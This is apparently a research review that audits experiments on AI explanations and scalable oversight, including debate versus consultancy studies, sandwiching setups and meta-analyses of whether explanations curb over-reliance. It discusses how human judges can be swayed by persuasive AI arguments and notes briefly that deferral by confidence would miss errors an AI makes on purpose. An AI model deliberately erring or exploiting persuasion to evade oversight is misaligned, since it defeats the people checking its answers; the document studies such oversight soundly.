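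### The first day and the hundredth

Most results so far come from people who were new to the explanations. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 addressed how behaviour changes with repeated use.

A single average hides several effects of help that can be measured separately. The immediate effect is the change when someone first gets help, and the habituation effect is the further change from having had the help all along. Their sum is the global effect, which is what an organisation would see after adopting the tool. The skilling effect compares people who lose the help after long use with people who never had it.

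The same definitions work for explanations if the comparison group still sees the AI's answer. Suppose explanations raise the share of AI errors that people catch by 4 points on the first day, but six months of mostly correct advice then lower that share by 6 points because people stop reading the explanations. The global effect is −2 points, but a one-session experiment would measure +4. The effect could also improve over time. The fraud analysts said they might come to trust explanations, and so work faster, if they could see how accurate past ones had been.

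Switching people between conditions doesn't solve this, because what they learn in one carries over to the other. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) simulated two judges whose responsiveness to an algorithm depends on how often they see it. The measured effect was larger when one judge handled all the algorithm-assisted cases than when the two split them equally, although the cases were the same. To address carryover, Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some people the tool throughout, giving others none, and starting or stopping its use at staggered times for the rest.

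### Online panels and participants who use AI

Online panels remain the only affordable source of large samples, and a well-run panel study can still show how people in general read an explanation. But participants may be careless and, increasingly, may not write their own answers. Careless participants are easy to spot when they leave a written question blank or answer with nonsense, as many did in the study by Alufaisan and colleagues. Participants who paste the question into a chatbot are harder to spot because its answers are fluent and relevant.

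Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk used a language model when asked to summarise a text. The temptation to use one is strong in writing tasks, so the figure doesn't apply to judging photographs of meals under time pressure. It also can't show how common the practice is today, because models have since become far better and more widely used.

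When participants copy a chatbot's answers, the damage to a study depends on which participants do it. If 30% of every group copy the answers and ignore the explanation, they dilute the explanation's effect, as inattentive participants do. They also distort the comparison with people working alone. If the chatbot is right 85% of the time and unaided people 65%, the group meant to work alone will average 71%, which makes AI support look less useful than it is.

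Unequal chatbot use between groups is worse, because a larger sample doesn't fix the bias. Long explanations might lead more participants to give the task to a chatbot, and the group with explanations would then score higher because more of its answers came from a better AI. In the AI-only group, a participant who asks a chatbot why the answer might be right gets an explanation that the researchers meant to withhold. Researchers use participants' written reasons to screen out careless participants and to see whether people understood the model, but those reasons lose much of their value in either case.

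Researchers can limit copying by using images, short time limits and software that records pasted text. But short time limits also leave participants less time to read an explanation, which may remove the effect the study was designed to measure. Professionals can consult a chatbot too, and if they do so in their daily work, an experiment that forbids it doesn't test the job as they do it.

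## What have experiments on human oversight of stronger AI established?

In the experiments described so far, someone could establish whether the AI was right, but scalable oversight is meant for AI systems that know more than anyone available to check them. Researchers can't test that situation directly because they need the right answers to score people's verdicts, so they make the judge weaker instead. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, called sandwiching, in which a non-expert judges an AI that knows more about the subject and experts supply the answers.

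### Stand-ins for a stronger AI

One common way to simulate a stronger AI is to let it read a long story that the judge can't see. The judge then has to answer a question about the story from what the AI quotes and argues. The AI has more information than the judge, but doesn't necessarily reason better. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that debate's benefit in such experiments weakens when judges can see the text. Some of the benefit therefore probably came from debaters finding the relevant passages.

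Another stand-in is a judge without training in the subject, such as a layperson answering questions about surgery. The third is a weaker AI model judging a stronger one, which makes thousands of trials feasible but involves no people.

A much stronger AI would probably surpass its judges in knowledge, reasoning and persuasion at once, and no stand-in reproduces all three advantages together. Persuasion matters because Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues found that the style and order of arguments can sway human judges regardless of which side is right (*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 2026).

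The comparison condition matters as much as the stand-in. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides. In consultancy, a single AI argues for an answer that the researchers assign at random, so the AI argues for the wrong answer half the time, and a judge who always believes it scores 50%. In open consultancy, the AI chooses which answer to argue for, so a judge who always believes it is as accurate as the AI. Open consultancy is much harder for debate to beat, and it is closer to how people use AI now.

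### The first experiments with people

Parrish and colleagues tested one-turn and two-turn debates in 2022, with hard reading-comprehension questions. The debates didn't help people answer.

In the same year, Bowman and colleagues let people chat with a language model about exam and reading-comprehension questions. People with the model did better than both people alone and the model alone. The data include about 400 answers from assisted people on each task, and a replication of the same size.

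Michael and colleagues (2023) hid the story from the judges and found that they did better with debate than with consultancy. Khan and colleagues (2024) found the same with language models as debaters. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports that non-expert human judges in the Khan study reached 88% accuracy. Khan and colleagues also found that judges did worse as the consultant became more capable, because they agreed with it more often.

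By 2024, there was evidence that debate beats consultancy when the AI can read something the judge can't, but these results don't show that it beats open consultancy.

### Can people improve on an AI that is usually right?

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested people against this harder standard. In their first study, 192 online participants each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They first answered alone, then questioned the chatbot GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and answered again. The researchers had put every question to the chatbot beforehand, and gave each person three it had got right and one it had got wrong. Participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

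People answered 55% of questions correctly alone and 71% after using the chatbot, which was significantly below the chatbot's own 75% (p = 0.007). Across 768 questions, they corrected 72 of the chatbot's 192 wrong answers. But their overall score of 71% implies that they got about 100 of the 576 questions wrong that the chatbot had answered correctly.

Half the participants also read AI-written arguments for both answers before chatting, which is close to a one-turn debate. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others. The researchers had planned the sample to give 85% power to detect an effect of 0.2 between assisted people and the chatbot, a comparison that uses all 192 participants. The comparison between the two protocols has only 96 people per group, so its minimum detectable effect is 0.4, or about 8 percentage points. The 95% interval for the 4-point difference is about −2 to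 +10 points, so the study doesn't show that the arguments were useless.

An exploratory analysis was more encouraging. People who read both arguments were more accurate on the questions that the chatbot had got wrong (p < 0.001). With 72 of the 192 answers right overall, an ordinary test would give a p-value that low only if the gap were at least about 23 percentage points, such as 50% against 25%. The questions came from a pool of 192, so the result doesn't depend on just a few of them.

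But each person saw only one such question, and the researchers hadn't planned the test. In 20 of the 72 successes, the chatbot had changed its answer and argued for the right one during the experiment, so people who agreed with it weren't catching an error. In 40 others, people got the chatbot to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. The finding should be replicated with many more AI errors per person. The group that read both arguments also gave less accurate final probability estimates overall (p = 0.006), probably because the arguments made people less willing to trust an AI that was usually right.

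The second study was smaller but much more precise. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of web research per question. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer and argument, and the answer was right 75% of the time. Half also saw GPT-4's list of questions they might research to check the answer. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it.

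With 48 answers from each person, the 95% interval for the list's effect is only about −3 to +1 points. If the effect varied from question to question with a standard deviation of 10 points, the interval would widen to about −5 to +2. This null result rules out a large benefit from these lists, but better lists might still help, since experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to be useful.

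The lists seemed to do harm in the first wave of recruits (p = 0.027) but not in the second, who earned a $15 bonus for each right answer. A direct comparison of the waves gives a p-value of about 0.07, so it isn't clear that the bonus changed the lists' effect.

In both waves, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong. They may have treated confirmation of any one claim in its argument as support for the conclusion. The programmers who missed silent defects in an AI agent's code were just as confident. Ten people, recruited separately, did the research without seeing GPT-4's answer and scored 73%. With so few people, the interval runs from about 64% to 82%, too wide to show whether seeing the AI's answer helped.

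### Why did people beat the model in 2022?

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the conversations from Bowman and colleagues' experiment. On exam questions, people who ended up with the right answer had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up wrong. The gap was larger in the replication (3.6 versus 5.8). On reading comprehension, the number of messages was not clearly related to whether people ended up right.

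The reanalysis suggests that people answered exam questions themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the model told them. This strategy would outscore either the person or the model alone as long as each knew things the other didn't, even if nobody caught an error by questioning the model. It would no longer outscore the model once the model knew everything the person knew.

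That explanation is plausible, but the message counts are weak evidence for it. People ask more about questions they find hard, and they get hard questions wrong more often, so more messages would go with more errors even if every message helped. To tell these explanations apart, an experiment would have to randomly vary how many messages people could send.

People can improve on an AI that is more accurate than they are overall when they decide only the cases where it is least confident. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, the AI was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences. On the 280 where it was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of unaided people. Letting people decide those 280 raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when they were shown the AI's search results and quotations.

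The researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences, which makes the result look slightly better than it should. The method also depends on the AI being unsure when it is wrong, so it would miss errors that the AI makes confidently, including any it makes on purpose.

### Debates about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues asked whether debate works on subjects about which people already have firm views. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges decided whether scientific claims about the disease were true, before and after three rounds with GPT-4o, and they could put questions to it. Each protocol had 448 sessions. (The published averages imply that only about 51 of the 68 people judged debates.)

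Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The 10-point gap in final accuracy would still have a p-value of about 0.005 even if judges' abilities had a standard deviation of 8 points and the benefit of debate varied by 10 points across the 121 claims.

How much that gap matters depends on how often the consultant was wrong. In the published breakdown, judges were right in 84% of sessions when the consultant argued for the truth and in 37% when it argued for a falsehood. It argued for the truth in just under half the sessions, so judges' overall accuracy was 60%. If they had responded in the same way to a consultant that was right 75% of the time, they would have scored about 72%, slightly more than with debate. They would have done as well as with debate if the consultant had been right about 70% of the time.

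Debate therefore beat an adviser that was no more accurate than a coin toss, but the experiment doesn't show that debate would beat an ordinary AI system giving its honest opinion. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test with human judges and a modern frontier model in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy.

In the same paper, mainstream judges and sceptics both gained about 7 points from debate. The paper reports that debate helped mainstream judges most, because its advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for them and 4.7 for sceptics. Those advantages differ because mainstream judges did worse after consultancy and sceptics did better. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

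### Auditing the largest recent experiment

Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people in total. Each person chose between two statements about a scientific or technical development, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = 0.028 after correction) and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy (p = 1.0). The paper concludes that debate improves accuracy and consultancy doesn't.

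The appendix lists 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. Two other groups, whose sizes work out to 127 and 105 from the published percentages, also read a debate and answered again before a group discussion. Their answers before the discussion therefore also test the effect of reading a debate. The table converts the percentages into numbers of people.

| | Consultancy | Debate, main group | Debate, all three groups |
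|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80 | 92 | 324 |
| Right before | 41 | 38 | 157 |
| Right after | 39 | 53 | 190 |
| Wrong at first, then right | 16 of 39 | 19 of 54 | 58 of 167 |
| Right at first, then wrong | 18 of 41 | 4 of 38 | 25 of 157 |
| Gain in points (95% interval) | −2.5 (−17 to 12) | 16.3 (7 to 26) | 10.2 (5 to 16) |

(With the 89 people in a fifth group, described below, these groups add up to 493, which is 14 fewer than the stated total.)

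The main debate group started 10 points below the consultancy group and below the 50% that guessing would give, so it had more wrong answers to correct. If some of that low score was bad luck, a second round of guesses would have moved the group back towards 50% without any help from debate. This effect, called regression to the mean, can't explain the whole gain, because 35% of those in the main group who were wrong switched answers, compared with 11% of those who were right (p = 0.008). With the same switching rates, a group that started at 51.3%, as the consultancy group did, would have gained about 12 points instead of 16.

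The three debate groups together started at 48.5%, so regression to the mean hardly affects them, and their 10-point gain is a better estimate of the benefit. The gain remains significant even if the benefit varied across the ten topics with a standard deviation of 10 points (p ≈ 0.02).

Comparing the two groups directly gives weaker evidence that debate works better than consultancy. After the task, debate judges in the main group were 8.9 points more accurate than consultancy judges (interval −6 to +24). Comparing gains instead of final scores adjusts for the groups' different starting points and gives a difference of 19 points (interval 2 to 36, p = 0.03). When all 324 debate judges are included, the difference in gains falls to 13 points (interval −3 to +28, p = 0.10). Debate probably did better, but the consultancy group is too small to confirm it.

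The power analysis called for 200 participants, 20 for each combination of protocol and prior belief, assuming a medium-sized interaction between the five protocols and people's prior beliefs. It did not cover the power to detect a gain within one group or a difference between debate and consultancy. With groups of 92 and 80 people, the study could reliably detect a difference in final accuracy only if it was about 21 percentage points or larger.

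The groups may also have differed in other ways. The paper describes random assignment to questions but not to protocols, and average pay was £16.93 an hour for debate and £11.48 for consultancy. Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people and kept 507. They removed some at random to balance prior beliefs, which is harmless in itself. They removed others for finishing too quickly or for failing an attention check that came after the debate or consultancy. If one format was duller or harder to follow, these later exclusions could have made the groups no longer comparable.

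A more basic problem with the questions is that, in all ten topics, the true side argues that a technology or discovery exists or is making progress. Scientists have photographed a black hole, for instance, and engineers have built working quantum computers. A debate that made people readier to believe in technical progress would have raised their accuracy on every topic. The debater on the true side could also cite names and dates, which its opponent had to explain away. Accuracy did improve on these questions, but a fair test of whether the true side wins debates needs topics where the claim of progress is sometimes false.

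The data don't support the paper's conclusion that the benefit carries over to related questions. Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different one on the same topic. They got 58.4% right, which is not significantly better than guessing. Their final accuracy was almost the same as the main debate group's, and Carro and colleagues took this as a sign that the benefit transfers. But the interval for the difference ran from −15.0 to +13.3 points. If there had been no transfer and people had guessed, they would have scored about 8 points below the main group, which is well inside that interval. By the equivalence rule described earlier, these data could show the two groups to be equivalent only to within about 13 points, and the whole gain from debate was only 10 to 16.

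The paper also reports that majority votes in groups of three raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%. The researchers formed these groups afterwards from people already in the debate experiments, so the result isn't independent confirmation that debate works. It also doesn't show that voting groups beat single judges, because 72 groups give a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Live discussion produced no visible gain in accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71 on a 100-point scale. Confidence also rose by 16 points with consultancy, although accuracy didn't improve.

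### Can AI judges stand in for people?

AI judges cost little enough to solve the problem of sample size. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 decisions from AI judges. But a precise estimate of how an AI judges debates is useful for human oversight only if people judge debates similarly.

Results from the model judges in the same experiment give reasons for doubt. Debate lowered accuracy from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 72.3% to 47.5% for Gemma 3 4B, a small model, but raised it from 84.8% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2. The contrast with people is partly due to prior knowledge, since the human debate judges started near 50% and had far more to learn than a model that started at 85%.

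To make the starting points more equal, the researchers instructed models to hold true or false beliefs about each topic. Claude Sonnet 4 then barely changed, but Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3% to 60.1%, almost exactly the same gain as the 324 people. The title's claim that weaker AI models don't correct their judgments is therefore too broad, because the result depends on which model judges. A model told to hold a false belief may also keep it because it is following that instruction.

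Judges with similar average accuracy can make different mistakes. In the COVID-19 study, GPT-4o judged the debates with 69.8% accuracy and people with 70.1%, but the model agreed with the human judges on 67.9% of individual claims. Rahman and colleagues compared this figure with 50%. However, two judges who are each right 70% of the time will agree on 58% of claims even if their errors are unrelated (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), so the agreement was about 10 points above chance. Giving GPT-4o the human judges' backgrounds and beliefs raised its accuracy to 78.5% but not its agreement with them. There was little overlap between the false arguments that fooled the model and those that fooled people, which matters more for oversight than average accuracy.

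AI judges might still rank oversight methods in the same order as people do. In the COVID-19 study, people and every type of AI judge did better with debate than with consultancy. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people appeared to do better with debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 lost accuracy with both. Two studies are too few to establish how often the rankings match, which would take many comparisons in which people and AI judges saw the same material.

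Studies with AI judges can suggest what to test on people. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models, each with a stronger and a weaker model, on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The stronger model proposed a solution and argued for it, and in the debate condition a second copy of the stronger model criticised the solution or agreed with it. The weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The study compared debate with open consultancy, the harder baseline to beat.

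In three of the five pairs, the critic raised the judge's score by between 7 and 16 points, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. In the other two it made no clear difference. The critic helped where it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. This explanation is a hypothesis, because there were only five pairs and the three successes came from the most capable models. The critic's opening statement alone gave nearly all the benefit. A single written criticism would be easy to test with people, because it takes much less time to read than a full debate.

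AI-only studies are more directly relevant when an AI will do the judging in practice, as when one model scores another's answers during training. These studies should test the AI judge that will be used, because success with one judge may not carry over to another. Their results can't support a claim that people could oversee the stronger model.

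## Which published conclusions about explanations survive?

Most experiments on explanations are too small to support a general conclusion. A meta-analysis can provide stronger evidence because it averages many experiments and gives more weight to the more precise ones. Haag's 2026 meta-analysis is the most comprehensive on the added effect of explanation.

### What went into the pooled effect

Haag searched three databases, followed citations in both directions and kept 33 studies from 27 papers. The effects in this table are standardised (g).

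| AI with explanations compared with | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No support (4,589 people) | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI-only support (7,706 people) | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| AI-only support, studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| AI-only support, some concerns about bias | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| AI-only support, studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

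The top row includes the benefit of the AI's answer. The two comparisons draw on partly different studies, so subtracting 0.09 from 0.52 doesn't give the answer's exact contribution, but the answer clearly accounts for most of the gain.

The 0.09 depends on which studies Haag included. Studies had to score decisions as right or wrong, which rules out experiments like the one on apartment prices. Haag also left out studies in which the same people worked under several conditions, as the fraud analysts did, because one condition can affect how people perform in the next. Prediction tests were excluded, as were papers for which Haag couldn't get a standard deviation (eight sets of authors never replied). The search covered feature attributions, similar examples and counterfactuals, so an experiment that tested only rationales written by a language model would not have qualified. The comparison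 group sometimes saw a confidence score as well as the AI's answer, which leaves less for an explanation to add.

### How solid is 0.09?

The pooled effect, an average of 68 comparisons from at most 33 studies, is narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.02). Haag split control groups that were shared between comparisons, but otherwise treated the comparisons as independent. Two explanations tested in one experiment share a task, an AI and a pool of participants, so their results are probably correlated. If accounting for this correlation increased the standard error by a fifth, the effect would no longer be significant.

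The result also depends on which studies count. Haag rated each study with a standard medical checklist, which looks for problems such as unclear randomisation, participants dropped after the fact and selective reporting. Leaving out the four studies at high risk of bias reduces the average to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15. Four studies are few, and their larger effects may come from their tasks as well as their flaws. (The paper also reports p = 0.02 for the studies with some concerns, but their interval includes zero and implies a p-value of about 0.14.)

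Effects seem to vary widely around the average. Chance explains only about half the variation among the 68 results. From the published figures, the true effects appear to have a standard deviation of roughly 0.2, so most settings would fall between −0.3 and +0.5. On that estimate, explanations do at least slight harm in about a third of settings. Haag attributes most of the variation to five extreme results, since removing them cuts the share that chance doesn't explain from 50% to 15%. But removing the most extreme results reduces the variation in almost any dataset, so this doesn't show that the five are mistakes.

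The pooled result rules out large average benefits more clearly. Its 90% interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.15, so by the equivalence rule described earlier, the average effect is smaller than 0.2, the conventional threshold for a "small" effect. The best available average therefore contradicts the claim that explanations typically produce even a small improvement, though it doesn't rule out such an improvement on a particular task.

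### Why the tests for publication bias settle little

Haag found no sign of publication bias with Egger's test, which checks whether smaller studies report larger effects. This pattern would appear if journals accepted small studies mainly when their results were impressive.

Multiplying the test's estimate by a study's standard error gives the implied exaggeration. For explanations compared with AI-only support, the estimate was 0.27 (95% interval −0.54 to 1.07). At the typical standard error in this pool, about 0.2, the best estimate implies an exaggeration of about 0.05, more than half the pooled effect, and the upper limit implies 0.21, more than twice the pooled effect. This non-significant result is an example of the uninformative null described earlier.

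Egger's test also needs studies of very different sizes, and it misses bias unrelated to size. For example, a team might measure accuracy in several ways and report the most favourable one. Journals might also prefer striking results, whether harms or gains, which would exaggerate the differences between studies without changing the average.

### Other syntheses, including one with 1,955 effects

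Schemmer and colleagues pooled nine articles in 2022 and found no significant added effect. Haag's first version, from 2024, covered 14 papers and estimated 0.09, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.18. The later version covered almost twice as many papers and again estimated 0.09, with an interval just narrow enough to exclude zero. The two versions share papers, so the second is not an independent replication of the first.

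Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 370 effects from 106 experiments that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. People with AI outperformed people alone, with an effect size of 0.64. The effect size was 0.62 with explanations and 0.65 without them.

Vaccaro and colleagues concluded that explanations made no difference and suggested that researchers might focus elsewhere. Their data don't justify that conclusion. If the two averages are independent, the interval for the difference runs from about −0.20 to +0.14, so the data are consistent with an added effect of 0.09.

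The same team has since automated the process in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find the papers, decide which ones qualified and extract the numbers. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 effects from 420 papers, all on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, and the gain was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). A second AI system checked the numbers from 30 papers and found no errors, which is reassuring, but a sample of 30 can't rule out errors in up to 10% of papers.

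This result and Haag's come from different comparisons, so they don't necessarily conflict. Haag compared people who saw explanations with people in the same experiment who saw only the AI's answer. *AutoAnalysis* measures the gain over people working alone, and compares that gain between experiments in which the AI gave explanations and experiments in which it didn't.

Suppose one set of experiments tests medical diagnosis. People get 50% right alone and 70% right with the AI's answer, whether or not they also see an explanation. These experiments show participants both the answer and the explanation, and find a gain of 20 points. Another set tests report editing, where the AI gives no explanation and raises scores from 60 to 65. Comparing the two gains would suggest that explanations add 15 points, although they add nothing in this example.

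Differences in task may well have confounded the comparison between studies with and without explanations. In the automated synthesis, people gained more from AI when it was better than they were (p = 0.007), and it outperformed them mainly in decision tasks. An AI that recommends a diagnosis is probably more likely to give reasons than one that drafts a paragraph. The researchers call their comparisons of study features exploratory, and they didn't correct for the number of features they tested. Smaller experiments also reported larger gains over people alone (p < 0.001).

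Rationales from language models may still help more than the older methods in Haag's pool. Testing this requires an AI-only condition in each experiment, which *AutoAnalysis* doesn't make a condition of inclusion.

### Do explanations improve accuracy beyond the AI's answer?

Across classification tasks, the average improvement from explanations is very small and may be zero. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) ran one of the largest direct tests in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, which included the review tasks that Guo and colleagues reanalysed. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer LSAT questions. About 100 people completed each condition. The researchers used an AI about as accurate as people, at 84% on the reviews and 65% on the LSAT, so that each could correct the other. One group saw the AI's answer with a confidence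 score. Another also saw an explanation: highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the LSAT.

None of the three differences in accuracy was significant. Converting the published test statistics gives differences of −0.17 standard deviations for beer, +0.17 for books and +0.06 for the LSAT. Their average is 0.02, with an interval from about −0.14 to +0.18. The experiment therefore rules out a substantial average gain on these items, but not a gain of 0.09 standard deviations. Highlights chosen by a human expert did no better than the AI's own.

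Some individual gains are too large to dismiss, such as those from written rationales in the LSAT experiment by Cohen and colleagues and from the best highlights in the paper-matching study. Bansal and colleagues also tested written arguments on LSAT questions but found almost no gain. Their comparison group saw a confidence score, and all participants received feedback after each answer, either of which could have reduced how much an explanation could help.

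### Is one type of explanation best?

Haag's results are weak grounds for choosing feature attributions over similar examples or counterfactuals. The average added effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Only the first is significantly different from zero, but the differences between the three are not significant (p = 0.49). In the 2024 version, feature attributions had the smallest effect, at 0.06, compared with 0.18 for examples and 0.17 for counterfactuals.

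The gap between feature attributions and counterfactuals is 0.13, with an interval from about −0.12 to +0.38. This doesn't show that the types of explanation are equally good, so Haag's conclusion that type has no systematic effect is too strong.

The categories may also be too broad to be useful. In the paper-matching study, one kind of highlighted text lowered accuracy on hard questions and another raised it. This suggests that designers should test the specific display they plan to use instead of looking for the best category.

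### Do explanations reduce over-reliance?

Researchers disagree most about this claim, and three experiments have produced three different answers.

Bansal and colleagues concluded that explanations make people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it is right. When the AI was wrong, explaining its answer lowered people's accuracy on beer reviews and LSAT questions but raised it by 5 points on book reviews. The AI made only eight errors among the 50 reviews in each set and seven among the 20 LSAT questions. If the effect of an explanation varies between errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average effect across eight errors is uncertain by about 7 points either way, however many people take part. The effects could therefore differ in sign because of which errors happened to be in each set. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the book result differed because most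 people could spot the AI's mistakes on books without help and so learned to trust it less.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, by Vasconcelos and colleagues, used mazes in which participants had to identify the correct exit out of four. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Half of the 340 people in the first study also saw the AI's route highlighted. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

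On small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to over-reliance. On large mazes (50 by 50 squares), people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers. The researchers argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. A small maze is easy to solve without help, so a highlighted route saves little work. A large maze takes a long time to solve, but following a coloured line until it hits a wall is still fairly quick.

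This is good evidence that explanations can reduce over-reliance, but it has limits. The team also predicted a reduction on medium mazes, which didn't appear. In later studies, over-reliance fell further when the route was easier to check, but the five studies aren't fully independent. Their stated sample sizes add up to 1,156, while the paper reports only 731 people, so some people must count in more than one study. The most important limit is that every wrong answer came with an explanation that exposed the mistake, which few real explanations do.

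Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the kind of text people now get from chatbots. Each of 308 participants answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, using an AI that was right half the time. Participants did not know how often it was right. The AI's answers came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The researchers had chosen 12 questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot got right, and they asked participants not to search the web.

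| Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Confidence when AI was right (1 to 7) | Confidence when AI was wrong (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.55 | 4.92 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.26 | 5.47 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.50 | 5.43 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.83 | 5.61 |

Averaged over the conditions with and without sources, explanations raised acceptance of right answers by about 9 points and of wrong answers by about 7. The interval for wrong answers is roughly 2 to 11 points, but it applies only to these 12 questions. If the effect varied between questions with a standard deviation of 10 points, the p-value for wrong answers would rise from about 0.006 to 0.08. Without sources, explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by only 4.6 points, which is not significant on its own.

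Sources had a more useful effect, lowering acceptance of wrong answers by about 8 points on average and raising acceptance of right answers. The links were real and mostly accurate, so invented or irrelevant sources might not help. Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link. When people did click, they were right on 37% of the questions the AI got wrong, compared with 24% when they had links but didn't click. People chose whether to click, so clicking may not have caused the whole difference.

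Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People accepted 70% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% with consistent ones (p = 0.002). According to the paper's introduction, contradictions also reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation. But people accepted 73% of wrong answers when they saw no explanation, and the 3-point difference could easily be due to chance. A visible contradiction removed the harm of the explanation but didn't make people more careful than they were with no explanation. The three questions may also have differed from the rest in other ways, since the researchers didn't assign contradictions at random.

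### Does the cost of checking reconcile these results?

Differences in how hard the AI's answers are to check explain much of the pattern. Reading a beer review takes a few seconds, and highlighted words save little of that time. They also don't show that the AI has misread the review. In the experiment with language models, people couldn't check an unfamiliar fact unless they had sources or the explanation contradicted itself. In both of those situations, they accepted fewer wrong answers than people given an ordinary explanation. Sources did add time, about 30 seconds per question when the AI was wrong and gave no explanation.

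Effort is only part of it, because a quick check is worth making only if it is likely to reveal an error. For someone deciding whether to check:

value of checking = P(AI is wrong) × P(the check reveals it) × value of correcting the error

Suppose the AI is wrong one time in five and correcting an error is worth 60 pence. If the explanation always exposes errors, as the maze routes did, checking it is worth 12 pence on average. If it exposes one error in four, like the paragraphs that contradicted themselves, checking is worth 3 pence. Someone who values the effort of checking at 5 pence should check in the first case and accept the AI's answer in the second.

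Two results don't fit the theory well. It doesn't explain why the same kind of highlight hurt people on beer reviews and helped them on book reviews, though eight errors per set are too few to support a firm conclusion. It also predicted an effect on medium mazes that the researchers didn't find. Apart from the mazes, this account was developed after the results were known. None of the three papers used a task that people do at work and varied both the effort a check takes and its chance of revealing an error.

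Explanations can therefore reduce over-reliance when they make the AI's errors much easier to see, but the general claim that explanations reduce over-reliance does not hold.

### Do explanations raise confidence and acceptance regardless of correctness?

The evidence on confidence is stronger. Without sources, explanations raised confidence by 0.71 points on the seven-point scale when the AI was right and by 0.55 when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues also asked people to rate how well the response justified its answer. Explanations raised that rating from 2.58 to 5.52 for right answers and from 2.81 to 5.51 for wrong ones, so people found the arguments for wrong answers just as good. When the AI was wrong, explanations also reduced the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%. That is a bad sign for oversight, because asking a follow-up question is one of the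 few ways an ordinary user can discover an error.

The fraud analysts and the students in Cohen and colleagues' puzzle experiment also grew more confident without becoming measurably more accurate. This effect has appeared with several kinds of task and explanation, although confidence did not change significantly in the nurse scheduling experiment.

Explanations raise acceptance of AI answers less consistently. In the language-model experiment, they led people to accept both right and wrong answers more often, while people given large mazes accepted fewer wrong answers. In the LSAT experiment by Cohen and colleagues, rationales helped students follow right answers and correct wrong ones.

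Explanations that only make people more compliant can still raise average accuracy if the AI is usually right, as the calculation for the medical students showed. In the language-model experiment, explanations raised agreement with the AI by about 9 points when it was right and 7 points when it was wrong. Because the AI was wrong half the time, accuracy rose by only 1 point. If people had responded the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time, accuracy would have risen by about 7 points. This effect may explain some of the small positive average in Haag's data.

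### Do explanations produce human-AI synergy?

On average, people working with AI do worse than whichever of the two does better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues put the difference at −0.23 (interval −0.39 to −0.07), and *AutoAnalysis* puts it at −0.35 for generative AI (−0.52 to −0.18). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 effects because few experiments measured the AI alone.

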